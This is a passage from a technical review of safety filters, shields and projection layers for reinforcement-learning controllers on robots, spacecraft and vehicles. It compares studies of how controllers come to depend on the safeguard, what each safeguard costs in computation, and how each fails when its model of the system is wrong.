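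For docking, they used both explicit and implicit versions of a switching safeguard and of an optimizing one based on barrier constraints. The pendulum had only an implicit switching safeguard. They trained PPO and SAC controllers in up to five ways:

- without a safeguard
- without a safeguard, but with a penalty for violations
- with a safeguard and no penalty
- with a safeguard and an intervention penalty
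- with a safeguard, recording the executed action as if the policy had proposed it

Each combination had ten training runs, and each trained controller ran 100 test episodes with the safeguard on and 100 with it off. The table gives PPO's success rates for two-dimensional docking, first with the safeguard on, then with it off.

| Safeguard | Trained without it, violation penalty | Trained with it, no penalty | Trained with it, intervention penalty |
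|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit switching | 67% / 68% | 85% / 83% | 88% / 89% |
| Implicit switching | 91% / 93% | 92% / 34% | 73% / 46% |
| Explicit optimizing | 68% / 69% | 96% / 23% | 93% / 80% |
| Implicit optimizing | 78% / 76% | 96% / 19% | 95% / 77% |

Without an intervention penalty, three of the four safeguards produced strong dependence, as measured by the docking counts in the table. The fourth, explicit switching, also produced dependence, but it appears in limit violations rather than dockings. With that safeguard off, controllers trained without the penalty violated a limit on 155 of 230 steps in an average episode, while those trained with the penalty did so on about one step in 565.

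The penalty worked less well with the optimizing safeguards. It was only 0.001 per step, compared with a reward of 1 for docking. Controllers trained with the explicit optimizing safeguard triggered it on 199 steps per episode, for a total penalty of about 0.2, which did little to discourage reliance on the safeguard. Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of the penalty's size to future work.

They conclude that explicit switching is the best safeguard to train with. They suggest that a switch leaves the learner free to explore because it intervenes only at the last moment, whereas an optimizing safeguard steers the learner away from the boundary early. This ranking is uncertain because results vary widely even between controllers trained the same way. Controllers in the first column never trained with a safeguard, so their four results with the safeguard off should be repeats of one experiment,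 but they range from 68% to 93%. The drops from above 90% to below 35% are more convincing because they compare the same controllers with the safeguard on and off.

In three dimensions, the intervention penalty removed nearly all the dependence on three safeguards. The implicit optimizing safeguard failed altogether. Switching it on for controllers trained with only a violation penalty cut success from 80% to 3%. Adding the safeguard late doesn't explain this drop, because controllers trained with it did equally badly. It intervened on practically every step, and three differently trained groups of controllers had identical average returns with it on, so it was evidently determining the spacecraft's motion regardless of what the controllers proposed.

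PPO controllers that recorded the executed actions as their own, instead of the ones they proposed, lasted all 200 steps on the pendulum with the safeguard but only 65 on average without it. PPO trained this way almost never learned to dock. OptLayer's policy also failed when it learned from corrections alone. The other pendulum controllers hardly ever triggered the safeguard after training and did about equally well without it.

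Hamilton and colleagues report that dependence was less common with SAC. The docking results support this only weakly, because SAC docked in at most 6% of two-dimensional episodes under any condition. Its returns could also fall sharply when the safeguard was off, in one case from about 0 to −42.

Overall, they found that training with a violation penalty and no safeguard was most effective. Where training itself must be safe, they recommend a safeguard with an intervention penalty. They measured effectiveness with the safeguard off, which favours controllers that don't need one. For an engineer who plans to keep the safeguard, performance with it on matters more.

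### Adding a safeguard after training

A safeguard added at deployment prevents violations if its assumptions hold, but *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that it may force the system into safe but suboptimal behaviour. A policy trained without the safeguard may also keep proposing actions that the safeguard blocks, which causes chatter.

In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) measured this effect on a simulated quadrotor with a predictive safety filter. The quadrotor had to follow a figure-eight, but its position limits were 5% smaller than the path, so perfect tracking would violate them. They trained PPO controllers either without the filter or with three changes: the filter corrected every action, the reward included a penalty proportional to the squared correction, and every episode started in a state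 from which the filter could find a safe plan.

The maximum possible return was 250. These are the averages over five training runs and 100 starting states:

| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200 | 222 |
| No filter, violation penalty of 0.1 | 210 | 222 |
| Filter, correction weight 0.1 | 213 | 11 |
| Filter, correction weight 1 | 214 | 31 |
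| Filter, correction weight 10 | 211 | 211 |
| Filter, correction weight 100 | 202 | 202 |

Adding the filter after ordinary training reduced the return from 222 to 200. Some of this loss was unavoidable, since the unfiltered drone could earn reward outside its limits. Training with the filter recovered up to 14 points, but a well-chosen violation penalty recovered 10 without the filter during training. The filter had a clearer advantage in safety during training, where it reduced violations from at least 67% of steps to about 0.2%. The remaining violations probably occurred because the researchers had softened the filter's limits so that it could always find a solution.

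With a correction weight of 0.1 or 1, the controllers depended on the filter almost completely. With a weight of 10, removing the filter no longer reduced the average return, but the return with the filter on was about 3 points lower. Controllers trained at every weight still violated constraints without the filter, though higher weights reduced the number of violations. A controller can therefore keep its task performance without the filter and still depend on it for safety.

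The researchers then flew a real Crazyflie 2.0, a small quadrotor, with controllers trained in simulation. Each controller flew a figure-eight five times with the filter on. Training with the filter and a correction weight of 1 gave a return of 316 out of 375, compared with 264 after training with neither a filter nor a penalty. This 20% gain was larger than in simulation. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues suggest that this is because the filter was more conservative on the real drone, so adding it changed the system more. But a controller trained without the filter and with a violation penalty of 1 reached 312 and flew more smoothly. The hardware results support training with some form of safety signal, but performance alone gives little reason to choose the filter over a penalty. The researchers did not fly the real drone without the filter, so these tests did not measure dependence.

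*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), a study of robots competing in a touchdown game, treats using the same filter in training and deployment as critical. It describes the policy as learning to "cooperate with the filter" by choosing strategies that avoid unnecessary overrides. Zhang and colleagues likewise keep FAITH's policy and filter together at deployment.

### Learning without the override

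In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) trained policies to choose both an action and how long to hold it. Longer intervals save communication and computation but are riskier. Their safeguard predicts the next state. If a safety-critical quantity such as the tilt would exceed a threshold, the safeguard substitutes a linear backup controller at the shortest interval. Each override also reduces the learner's reward by 100 points.

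Disabling both the override and its penalty shortened the average interval and let the systems stray further from their targets:

| System | Average interval with override (s) | Without override (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.385 | 0.266 |
| Cart with a pole | 0.308 | 0.167 |
| Planar quadrotor | 0.281 | 0.222 |

This ablation appears to compare separately trained policies, so it measures how much the safeguard helps training, not what happens when someone removes it afterwards. Haroon and colleagues explain that the override lets the learner try long intervals without losing control. Since they removed the penalty along with the override, the results don't separate their effects.

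The three-dimensional quadrotor offers more direct evidence about dependence. After training, its policy triggered no overrides in any reported test, including tests with the mass changed by 30%, so switching the safeguard off would have changed nothing in those runs. The cart's policy was less independent, triggering the override in only 0.04% of decisions under normal conditions but in 13.9% when the mass was 30% lower. A low intervention rate in familiar conditions is therefore not enough to justify removing a safeguard.

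### Training for later removal

Engineers may want to remove a safeguard if the deployed robot lacks the computing power or measurements to run it. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) combines a barrier function filter during training with a reward for proposing actions that already satisfy the barrier condition. A Unitree G1 humanoid trained this way in simulation avoided obstacles and climbed stairs in the real world without a filter.

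The method may not extend to harder settings. Gadipudi and colleagues implemented it with SAC and removed the filter for testing. A single robot collided in at most 4% of episodes, but teams of three had collisions in 3% to 67%, depending on the scene and how the robots moved and sensed their surroundings. The humanoid controller used PPO and did not have to coordinate with other robots, so these results are only indirect evidence about it.

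The proposed method also trains the policy to imitate the filter in artificial near-collision states. In the crossing task, adding this imitation to SAC reduced the share of episodes with collisions from 98.3% to zero. With 16 robots, 13% of episodes still had a collision, and replacing SAC with implicit Q-learning lowered this to 7%. Covering the missing near-collision states therefore reduced collisions more than changing the learning algorithm did.

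They also proved a limit on the damage from imperfect imitation. Let h be the distance left before a robot enters a safety margin of width ρ around an obstacle. The filter requires

rate of change of h ≥ −αh.

If the policy falls short of this requirement by at most ν, then h can never drop below −ν/α, because at that value even the weakened requirement stops h from falling. The robot avoids collision if ν is less than αρ. With α = 1 per second and a margin ρ of 0.1 m, for example, a shortfall below 0.1 m/s never causes a collision, however long the robot runs. The proof applies to robots that choose their velocity directly. For robots that choose their acceleration, the corresponding bound could use up most of the margin, so the researchers relied on tests.

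The policies with local sensing had no collisions in 1,800 simulated episodes on the training scenes. In 17 of 18 flights with teams of up to five real Crazyflies, every drone reached its goal without contact, with no filter at any point.

### When a safeguard costs no long-run performance

If the safeguard stays on, the remaining concern is whether training with it limits how good the controller can become. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues proved in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that it need not. Their theorem concerns a perfect filter, which meets two conditions in every state from which the system can stay safe forever:

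1. It always executes a safe action.
2. It leaves every safe action unchanged.

The second condition makes the filter as permissive as possible. Neither condition specifies which safe action must replace an unsafe one, so a filter that uses projection and one that switches to full braking can both be perfect.

The proof compares the best possible returns with and without the filter. If φ(s, a) is the action executed when the policy proposes a, the best return V in the filtered system satisfies

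V(s) = max over all proposals a of [r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ · expected V(next state)].

The first condition ensures that φ(s, a) is always safe. The second ensures that the filter returns any safe proposal unchanged, so every safe action can be reached. Maximizing over all proposals is therefore the same as maximizing over all safe actions, which gives the equation for the best safe policy. Because γ is below 1, this equation has only one solution, so the best return in the filtered system equals the best return of any safe policy. A policy within ε of the first is therefore also within ε of the second, provided that it runs through the same filter.

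The theorem is fully compatible with dependence, because it promises nothing about the policy once the filter is off.

A filter that is too cautious violates the second condition. Suppose the vehicle's filter requires it to stop at least 2 m before the wall. From 10 m away at 4 m/s, coasting uses exactly the remaining 8 m, so the filter rejects every positive acceleration. If the task is to park 1 m from the wall, training cannot produce a policy that does so through this filter. The theorem does not bound such losses.

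Real safeguards fail the assumptions in several ways:

- Few can identify every safe action. Exact numerical methods for computing the largest safe set do not scale beyond about six continuous state variables, so engineers use smaller sets or learned approximations. A smaller set excludes safe actions, and a learned one may also admit unsafe ones.
- The filter, dynamics and rewards must not change over time. A filter that keeps learning alongside the policy, as FAITH's does, violates this assumption.
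- Training must start in states from which the system can stay safe.
- The learning algorithm must converge in the filtered system, which requires suitable step sizes and enough exploration. The theorem does not rule out practical failures such as the zero-gradient problem.

The ray mask also changes safe actions, so it is not a perfect filter by this definition. But it can produce every safe action from some proposal, so the argument about the best return still applies.

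Oh and colleagues tested two approximate filters on a simulated car with 40 or more sensor readings, using SAC and five training runs per method. Both filters switched to a learned fallback when they rejected an action. One relied on a learned estimate of safety and allowed some violations, though fewer than either unfiltered method. The other simulated the proposed action followed by the fallback to check that the car could stop, and it had no violations during training.

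Policies trained with either filter matched or exceeded the final returns of ordinary SAC and a constrained training method. On a task that rewarded driving fast around a circle inside a walled area, the policy trained with the simulation-based filter also learned faster and reached a higher final return, probably because the filter kept it from wasting time on crashes. These results suggest that a checker with a fallback need not hinder training, even when its filter is imperfect. They don't show whether the policies were optimal, because nobody knows the best safe return on these tasks.

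## How much computation does each method need?

In published measurements, a projection with 6 to 56 limits typically takes about 0.1 to 7 milliseconds, which is fast enough for many control loops. Training through the projection takes much longer, because each update may have to solve and differentiate the problem for a whole batch of states. A checker adds no such work to an update. It needs computation when it chooses an action, and the amount depends on how long a backup manoeuvre it simulates or how many actions it samples.

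The average time per decision determines how long a training run takes and how much it costs, but whether a controller meets its deadlines depends on the slowest decision. If a robot needs a new action every 10 ms, a safeguard that averages 1 ms but sometimes takes 50 ms will sometimes miss the deadline.

| Method | Main work in choosing an action | Extra work in a training update |
|---|---|---|
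| Checker with resampling | One test per draw | None from the test itself |
| Checker with a fallback | Simulating the backup | None |
| Projection in the environment | One QP | None |
| Projection in the policy | One QP | A QP and its derivative for each state in the batch |
| Ray mask in the policy | A linear program, plus a larger program if the centre is unknown | The same programs and their derivatives for each state |
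| Frank–Wolfe | One QP if the proposal is unsafe | A projection and a search for the furthest safe action, for each state |

### Choosing an action

Pham and colleagues timed OptLayer while training the simulated six-joint arm. An average training step, including the physics simulation and network updates, took 60 ms without the layer and 64 ms with it. They do not name the hardware for this experiment, though they used an eight-core computer for their two-joint arm. In the extra 4 ms, the layer ran ten interior-point iterations, each of which solved a linear system with 118 unknowns: six joint movements, 56 slacks and 56 multipliers. None of these training runs passed a gradient through the layer, so the 4 ms does not include differentiation.

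Training for 7,000 episodes took 10 hours 19 minutes without the safety layer and 12 hours 28 minutes with it. The layer adds 4 ms per step, which accounts for only about 47 minutes of the difference. Most of the rest comes from longer episodes, since no collisions cut them short. Learning from both proposals and corrections still reached the target reward sooner than unconstrained training (5 hours 48 minutes versus 7 hours 53 minutes) because it needed fewer episodes.

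Resampling avoids most of these optimization problems. Hung and colleagues counted the QPs that each method solved during training, and ARAM needed fewer than its competitors, mostly by two to five orders of magnitude. They also timed a million actions from each trained policy. The table converts their results to microseconds per action:

| Task | TD3 with projection | SAC with projection | Frank–Wolfe | FlowPG | ARAM |
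|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-joint arm | 71 | 303 | 67 | 71 | 45 |
| HalfCheetah | 212 | 254 | 180 | 211 | 57 |
| Hopper | 99 | 175 | 89 | 103 | 62 |
| Hopper at a target speed | 177 | 97 | 83 | 91 | 64 |

ARAM was fastest on all four tasks, but only by a factor of 1.3 to 6.8. Removing 99.9% of the QPs saves a smaller share of the time because the policy network still has to run and ARAM still projects the few forbidden actions that remain in testing. The timings also depend on more than the number of QPs. On the two-joint arm, the SAC version took four times as long as the TD3 version, even though 93% of the SAC version's proposals were already allowed, compared with 25% for the TD3 version.

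The computation needed by a checker with a fallback grows with the number of steps it simulates. Model predictive shielding with a 20-step backup simulates 21 steps per decision. If gatekeeper tries 20 switching times, each followed by a 20-step backup, it simulates 20 steps of the learned policy and 400 of the backup, which is 20 times as many steps in total. The backup simulations don't depend on one another, so a computer with enough parallel capacity can run them at the same time.

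### Training with and without the gradient

Walter and colleagues measured 10,000 training steps on the pendulum and divided the time by that of the same algorithm without a safeguard:

| Algorithm | Projection | Ray mask |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 4.5 | 8.1 |
| SAC | 4.8 | 7.5 |
| SHAC | 5.1 | 9.9 |

Only SHAC passed gradients through the safeguard, but its ratio for projection is only slightly higher than the others. SHAC differentiates the problems it already solved during simulation, so it doesn't need to solve any more for the update.

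The ray mask took almost twice as long as projection because the safe action set had to be derived from limits on states. The mask then needed a cone program to find the set's centre and a linear program to find the distance to its boundary. If the designer specifies the set as a zonotope, the mask needs only the linear program. Replacing the mask's Jacobian with the identity also removes the need to differentiate the mask, but it introduces the bias discussed earlier.

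Markgraf and colleagues compared training through the projection with training that used the same projection in the environment. They ran TD3 for 10,000 steps on an Intel Core i9-14900K processor, with cvxpylayers computing the derivatives. These ratios show how many times longer training took with the projection in the policy:

| Task | Plain layer | With distance loss | With penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|
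| Navigation | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| Pendulum | 6.0 | 5.6 | 5.5 |
| Quadrotor | 12.0 | 10.5 | 9.0 |
| Household energy | 12.3 | 12.4 | 12.5 |

Neither repair slowed training much, even though the penalty critic adds a network. An intervention penalty in the environment version also had almost no effect on training time, with ratios between 0.98 and 1.

Markgraf and colleagues attribute the extra time to the derivative calculations and find that it grows with the complexity of the projection. In the navigation task, the projection only has to keep the action, a single point, inside a set, while in the other three tasks it has to keep a whole set of possible next states inside another set. If the safe set is a zonotope with ten direction vectors, placing a point in it involves ten unknown coefficients, while placing a zonotope with five direction vectors in it involves 60, ten for the inner zonotope's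 centre and ten for each of its five vectors.

The number of projections probably matters as well. TD3 projects one action per step and stores the result when the safeguard is in the environment. When the safeguard is in the policy, each update needs projected actions for the sampled states and the states that followed them, which could mean 200 projections for a batch of 100. A solver can process some of these in parallel, so the time does not rise in proportion to their number. The extra projections would also explain why Kasaura and colleagues had to reduce their batches to 16 states to test training through the layer.

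### Why the ratios are so different

OptLayer made a step 1.07 times as long, while projection made Walter and colleagues' training about 4.5 to 5 times as long. These ratios don't show that OptLayer's solver is faster, because the baselines differ. OptLayer added 4 ms to a step that already took 60 ms, whereas Walter and colleagues simulated a pendulum, which takes very little time. Adding 4 ms to a 1 ms step would make it five times as long.

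The slowdown from training through a layer depends on how often the algorithm updates its networks and whether each update requires new projections. On the pendulum, SHAC took 5.1 times as long to train through a layer as it did without a safeguard. Markgraf and colleagues' ratios use another baseline, which already includes solving the projection. Multiplying their factor of 6.0 for the pendulum by Walter and colleagues' 4.8 for SAC suggests that training through a layer takes about 29 times as long as training without a safeguard. ARAM's figures of two to five orders of magnitude aren't comparable with these ratios because they refer to the number of optimization problems, not time in seconds.

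All these ratios also leave out work done before training, such as computing the safe set of states for the pendulum. Where the safe set can't be computed in advance, the safeguard may have to compute more at each step. Walter and colleagues conclude that a safeguard used only to speed up training needs either an informative safe set or a simulation that takes a lot of computation. OptLayer's arm is an example of the second, since each episode saved would have taken up to 100 slow steps.

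### The slowest decision

Computing deadlines are hard to meet on spacecraft because their processors have to tolerate radiation and tend to be outdated. In *Space Processor Computation Time Analysis for Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance*, Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) timed safeguards for a small spacecraft inspecting another one. Six barrier functions kept the inspecting spacecraft from colliding, straying too far or moving too fast. The researchers estimate the task needs at most ten decisions per second, which leaves 100 ms for each.

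The tests used three commercial Nvidia Jetson boards and a radiation-tolerant Unibap iX10, running only on each board's main processor. The table shows the iX10's times for filtering random actions. Typical times are averages over the middle half of the measurements for states known to be safe, while the longest times are the longest across all tested states.

| Safeguard | Typical time (ms) | Longest time (ms) |
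|---|---|---|
| QP with a precomputed safe region | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| QP with a 2-step simulated backup | 0.55 | 0.81 |
| QP with a 20-step simulated backup | 5.6 | 9.2 |
| Nonlinear solver, predicting 1 second ahead | 4.2 | 17,362 |
| Nonlinear solver, predicting 10 seconds ahead, tighter tolerance | 14.9 | 60,000 (cut off) |

With ten times as many backup steps, these filters took about ten times as long to run. A plain switching checker should need less time because it only simulates the backup, while the filters also track how each simulated state would respond to a change in the current state and then solve a quadratic program (QP).

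The nonlinear solver handles constraints on the predicted next state, which are not linear in the action. With the tighter tolerance and the ten-second prediction, its median time for safe states was 14 ms, well within the deadline. A few problems missed the deadline and ran for up to a minute, which raised the mean to 448 ms.

The time its slowest decisions took also depended on the learned controller. When a network with 11 inputs proposed the actions, the solver and network together never took more than 62 ms on the iX10. With a six-input network, some decisions again ran until the one-minute limit. Dunlap and colleagues explain that safer proposals make the solver's problem easier. This is a drawback because a safeguard is not supposed to rely on the controller. Even with the 11-input network's safer proposals, one decision took 1.9 seconds on a Jetson AGX Xavier.

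Dunlap and colleagues conclude that every safeguard except the nonlinear one can meet the deadline on all four processors. Their measurements mostly support this, with exceptions. On the Jetson Orin Nano, the QP with a precomputed safe region typically took 4.4 ms but once took 148 ms. A two-step backup filter took up to 543 ms on the AGX Xavier, although the filter's figures are so close to the nonlinear solver's that they may be a mistake.

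A decision could take longer than the longest time observed in testing. At ten decisions per second, the 10,000 tests behind each iX10 result correspond to less than 17 minutes of operation, and the 1,000 tests on each Jetson correspond to 100 seconds.

A safeguard needs a rule for what happens if its computation does not finish in time. A checker can treat a late answer as a rejection, but a projection has no fallback unless the designer adds one. Stopping after a fixed number of iterations, as OptLayer does, makes the computation time predictable but may reduce accuracy.

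Random resampling has no upper limit on time. If 78% of draws passed in every state, which was ARAM's average on HalfCheetah, ten draws in a row would fail about three times in ten million decisions. But the pass rate can be far lower in some states, so the designer should cap the number of draws and provide a fallback.

### Faster solvers

Walter et al. and Markgraf et al. both used general-purpose modelling software, which is convenient but slow. Walter et al. mention two improvements from the software's developers, a parallel interior-point solver and CVXPYgen, which generates a custom C solver for a given problem. Walter et al. did not time either one.

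The spacecraft tests suggest that software can greatly affect computation time. The QP with a precomputed safe region typically took 0.12 ms on the iX10 and 2.8 ms on the Jetson AGX Orin. The iX10 ran C++ code, while the Jetson ran Python and a robotics messaging system. The processors and QP solvers also differed, so the 23-fold difference cannot be attributed to compiled code alone.

Markgraf and colleagues expect three newer methods to reduce the computation that differentiable layers need, though they timed only cvxpylayers. The first is FSNet, a neural network by Nguyen and Donti that seeks a feasible solution to a constrained problem. The second is Frey and colleagues' (2025) method for differentiating nonlinear model predictive control, which is relevant to safeguards that plan several steps ahead. The third is Pinet, a projection layer for graphics processors.

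*Pinet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025) replaces one hard projection with many easy ones. It adds a variable for each inequality, which splits the constraints into one group of linear equations and another of upper and lower limits on single variables. Projecting onto the equations takes a matrix multiplication, and projecting onto the limits takes only clipping each variable to its limits. The layer alternates between the two projections while pulling the result towards the original proposal.

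For the two motors, the extra variable is their total power, w. The equation is w = a₁ + a₂ and the limit is w ≤ 1. Starting from the proposal (1, 0.6), with the method's two step-size parameters set to 0.5 and 1, the first iterations give:

| Iteration | Action | Total power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.6) | 1.6 |
| 2 | (0.8, 0.4) | 1.2 |
| 3 | (0.733, 0.333) | 1.067 |
| 4 | (0.711, 0.311) | 1.022 |

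Each iteration removes two thirds of the remaining excess, so the seventh is within 0.001 of the limit. The action approaches the exact answer, (0.7, 0.3), but always slightly overloads the supply. A designer who can't accept this could set the limit to 0.999. The action satisfies equality constraints at every iteration.

For the backward pass, Pinet applies the implicit function theorem at the point where the forward iterations converge. This gives a linear system, which a second iterative method solves without building the full matrix. Each step of this method takes about as much computation as one forward iteration.

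Grontas and colleagues tested Pinet on optimization problems with up to 1,000 variables, 500 equalities and 500 inequalities, using an AMD Threadripper PRO 5995WX processor and an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card. They compared it with a differentiable QP layer from the JAXopt library, which also runs on graphics cards and which they consider a stronger baseline than cvxpylayers. On the largest problems, the JAXopt layer took roughly 14 hours to make 12 passes through the 7,952 training examples, or about half a second per example in each pass. Pinet made 50 passes and finished orders of magnitude sooner. They also used Pinet to plan vehicle trajectories of up to 750 time steps, with about 9,000 variables and constraints.

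These gains are large, but the benchmark suits Pinet. Only the right-hand side of the equations changed between examples, so Pinet could prepare the matrix for its projection once and reuse it. The coefficients of the torque and collision limits on OptLayer's arm change with its pose, so Pinet would have to prepare a new matrix for each state. The arm's problem is also much smaller, so the speedup on 1,000 variables may not carry over.

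## How does each method fail when its model of the system is wrong?

Both checkers and projections can allow a crash if their model of the system is too optimistic. A projection is more vulnerable to model error because it puts corrected actions exactly on the modeled safety limit, where even a slight error in the unsafe direction causes a violation. A checker with a fallback usually leaves a larger safety margin after it rejects an action, but it gives no extra protection against the risky actions it accepts.

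| Fault | Projection or differentiable layer | Checker with a fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Model too optimistic | Corrected actions land beyond the real limit | Some accepted actions are unsafe, and the fallback may then fail |
| Model too cautious | Unneeded small corrections, or no solution at all | Unneeded fallback manoeuvres and frequent switching |
| Wrong safety gradient | The correction can make matters worse | No effect, because the check uses no gradient |
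| Relaxed constraints | Slack can hide a violation | No equivalent, unless the designer loosens the test |

### The vehicle with worn brakes

Suppose the vehicle again starts 10 m from the wall, moving toward it at 4 m/s, but can brake at only 1.5 m/s² while its safeguard still assumes 2 m/s².

| Acceleration in the first second (m/s²) | Stopping distance with assumed brakes (m) | Stopping distance with real brakes (m) | Weakest brakes that avoid the wall (m/s²) |
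|---|---|---|---|
| +0.745 | 10 | 11.9 | 2 |
| +0.7 | 9.9 | 11.7 | 1.95 |
| +0.21 | 8.5 | 10 | 1.5 |
| 0 (coasting) | 8 | 9.3 | 1.33 |
| Full braking | 4 | 5.3 | 0.8 |

If the policy proposes +2, the projection reduces it to +0.745. The vehicle then needs 11.9 m to stop and hits the wall at about 2.4 m/s. A checker with a fallback rejects +2 and brakes at once, stopping the vehicle in 5.3 m. Both safeguards use the same wrong number, but immediate braking leaves enough room to make up for the error.

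The checker loses this advantage if the policy proposes +0.7. Both safeguards pass that action unchanged, and the vehicle then needs 11.7 m to stop. Measuring the speed and distance again a second later doesn't help, because the only response left is full braking, which is too weak.

Designing for brakes of 1.5 m/s² lowers the largest allowed acceleration to about +0.21 m/s² and makes both safeguards safe. If the brakes are sound, however, this limit is about 0.54 m/s² lower than it needs to be.

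An overly cautious model affects the checker more than the projection. If the real brakes reach 2.5 m/s², every acceleration up to about +1.2 m/s² is safe. When the model assumes only 2 m/s² of braking, both methods reject +1 m/s², but the projection replaces it with +0.745 m/s², while the checker brakes fully.

These differences come from which action is executed, not from whether the checker is a black box. A checker that tests many candidates and executes the accepted one nearest the proposal also ends up close to the limit, so it has the same weakness as projection.

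### Errors that affect both methods

Wrong measurements can do as much harm as wrong dynamics. Suppose the vehicle's brakes work, but its sensor reads 10 m when the wall is 9 m away. The largest safe acceleration is about +0.39, yet both safeguards allow +0.745. Delay has a similar effect. If the vehicle coasts for the half second a command takes to reach the motors, it travels 2 m before responding, and the largest safe acceleration falls to zero.

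Errors are harder to notice when a learned model supplies both the training data and the safety test. *When World Models Lie* (2026) examines filters that learn entirely from rollouts imagined by a world model. Such a filter has blind spots wherever the imagined outcomes are wrong, and more training inside the same model can't reveal them. The paper proposes comparing predictions with what actually happens and using the error to adapt the safety analysis, and it tests this method on a simulated car and a simulated robot arm.

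Even a perfect model doesn't prevent every violation. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) tested a filter that had an exact simulator of robot manipulation tasks. The robots were controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements. The filter raised the share of safe episodes by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points across all eight combinations of policy and benchmark, but in one combination the share was still only 63.4%, up from 40.4%. Wrong dynamics can't explain the remaining violations, so a safeguard also needs to predict far enough ahead and have a good enough alternative action.

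### When a layer has no solution

A layer can fail even if its designer knows that the model is uncertain. For the vehicle, take the barrier function b = 4d − v², where d is the distance to the wall and v is the speed. It is zero or positive whenever brakes of 2 m/s² can stop the vehicle in time. The barrier condition limits the acceleration a to

a ≤ −2 + p·b/(2v).

A designer who knows that the brakes may deliver only 75% of the commanded force can require the condition to hold even at that level. The strongest guaranteed braking is then 1.5 m/s², so no command satisfies the condition once p·b/(2v) falls below 0.5. At 4 m/s with p = 1, this happens when the wall is less than 5 m away.

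With the real brakes, the vehicle needs 5.33 m to stop from that speed, so the QP still has a solution when a crash is already certain. The QP becoming infeasible is therefore no use as an early warning. The designer has to rebuild b for the weaker brakes, not just tighten the constraint.

Learned models create the same problem when they have little data. Capone, Cosner and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration*, point out that very high uncertainty can leave no input that satisfies a robust filter. Most methods then assume a safe backup controller exists. Their method instead collects more data while the system runs, using the barrier function to guide exploration. A related open problem, listed by Kushwaha and Biron, is satisfying safety and stability constraints at the same time when the model is uncertain.

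### Slack that relaxes the limit

Many layers avoid infeasible programs by adding a slack variable, which lets the solver violate a constraint but incur a penalty. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Emam, Notomista and colleagues, 2021) uses one for cases in which no input can satisfy the constraint. A squared penalty on the slack also has an effect when the constraint can be satisfied.

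Suppose the vehicle's layer minimizes

(a − u)² + l·ε², subject to a ≤ 0.745 + ε,

where u is the proposed action, ε is the slack and l is its price. If u exceeds the limit, the solution is

a = 0.745 + (u − 0.745)/(1 + l).

With u = +2 and a slack penalty of l = 100, the vehicle accelerates at +0.757 and needs about 4 cm more than the available 10 m. With l = 10, it needs about 33 cm more. A strict solution exists in both cases, but the solver returns the relaxed one and reports success, so engineers need to record the slack as well as the solver's status. A larger penalty reduces the excess distance but can make the program harder to solve accurately.

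### Corrections in the wrong direction

A wrong model affects a safety layer's two derivatives differently. The safeguard's Jacobian remains correct for the installed safeguard. But the derivative of predicted safety with respect to the action determines which way the layer moves an unsafe proposal, so if its sign is wrong, the layer moves the action towards danger.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) compares two ways of obtaining this safety derivative for a simulated Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. Both use a safety critic, a network trained on recorded runs. It predicts whether the robot will avoid a terminal failure, such as a fall, over a fixed number of future time steps. This horizon moves forward as the robot acts.

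The first version predicts the next state with a standard physics model, evaluates that state with a critic, and differentiates through both. The second version uses a critic that takes the state and action as input and learns from observed transitions, so it needs no physics model to calculate the derivative.

In either version, let g be the derivative of predicted safety with respect to the action. The layer requires gᵀa ≥ c, where c comes from a barrier condition, and executes

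a = u + g·max(0, c − gᵀu)/(‖g‖² + σ²/λ).

Here σ measures the disagreement among an ensemble of five critics, and λ is the penalty on slack. The correction always follows g, so if g points the wrong way, an accurate threshold c can't compensate.

Training took place on flat ground, with random changes to the robot's physical properties. In tests with stronger pushes on uneven ground, the version with the physics model raised false alarms. For about 15 steps in one test, its safety estimate fell to around 0.5 while the critic's value for the state that actually followed stayed close to 1, so the layer made unnecessary corrections. Ju and colleagues note that an error with the opposite sign would make the layer miss a real danger.

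Across five training runs per version, the state-action critic kept the robot upright more often than the physics-model version under external pushes, and it did slightly better with light action noise. The physics-model version did better when the noise was heavy and frequent. Ju and colleagues explain that the state-action critic is more sensitive to such noise because it takes the action directly as an input. Noise in the proposed actions does not necessarily make the physics model less accurate, so this result is consistent with choosing the derivative according to where errors are likely.

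A critic trained on observed transitions still depends on the conditions in its training data. In tests with pushes, the state-action critic classified 8.0% of unsafe episodes as safe on flat ground and 17.6% on uneven ground. Its average warning before a failure also shortened from 30 steps (about 0.6 seconds) to 25 (about 0.5 seconds).

Disagreement among the critics has two opposing effects in this layer. It makes the layer intervene earlier, because the safety estimate gives more weight to the pessimistic critics, but it also increases σ, which weakens the correction. With λ = 1,000, σ = 0.2 and a gradient of length 1, the layer relaxes the constraint by a negligible amount. If the gradient's length is only 0.006, the layer makes less than half of the required correction. It therefore relaxes the constraint most where the critics disagree and the gradient is small. This prevents huge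 corrections when a critic is nearly flat, but it loosens the constraint as uncertainty grows instead of adding a safety margin. All the tests were in simulation.

### When a checker trusts a bad fallback

The induction argument for a checker requires the fallback to work on the real system as it does in the model. If the vehicle's brakes are worn, the fallback itself fails, and the checker has no other action to use.

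Training can make rare errors common. A checker that wrongly accepts one action in a thousand looks reliable when engineers test random actions. But training favors actions that earn more reward, and the wrongly accepted actions may earn more than the safe ones. Suppose the vehicle trains in a simulator where its brakes slow it at 2 m/s², on a task that rewards reaching the wall quickly without touching it. The policy learns to accelerate up to the limit the checker allows. The vehicle never crashes in training, but it hits the wall on the road because the simulator and the checker both overestimate its brakes.

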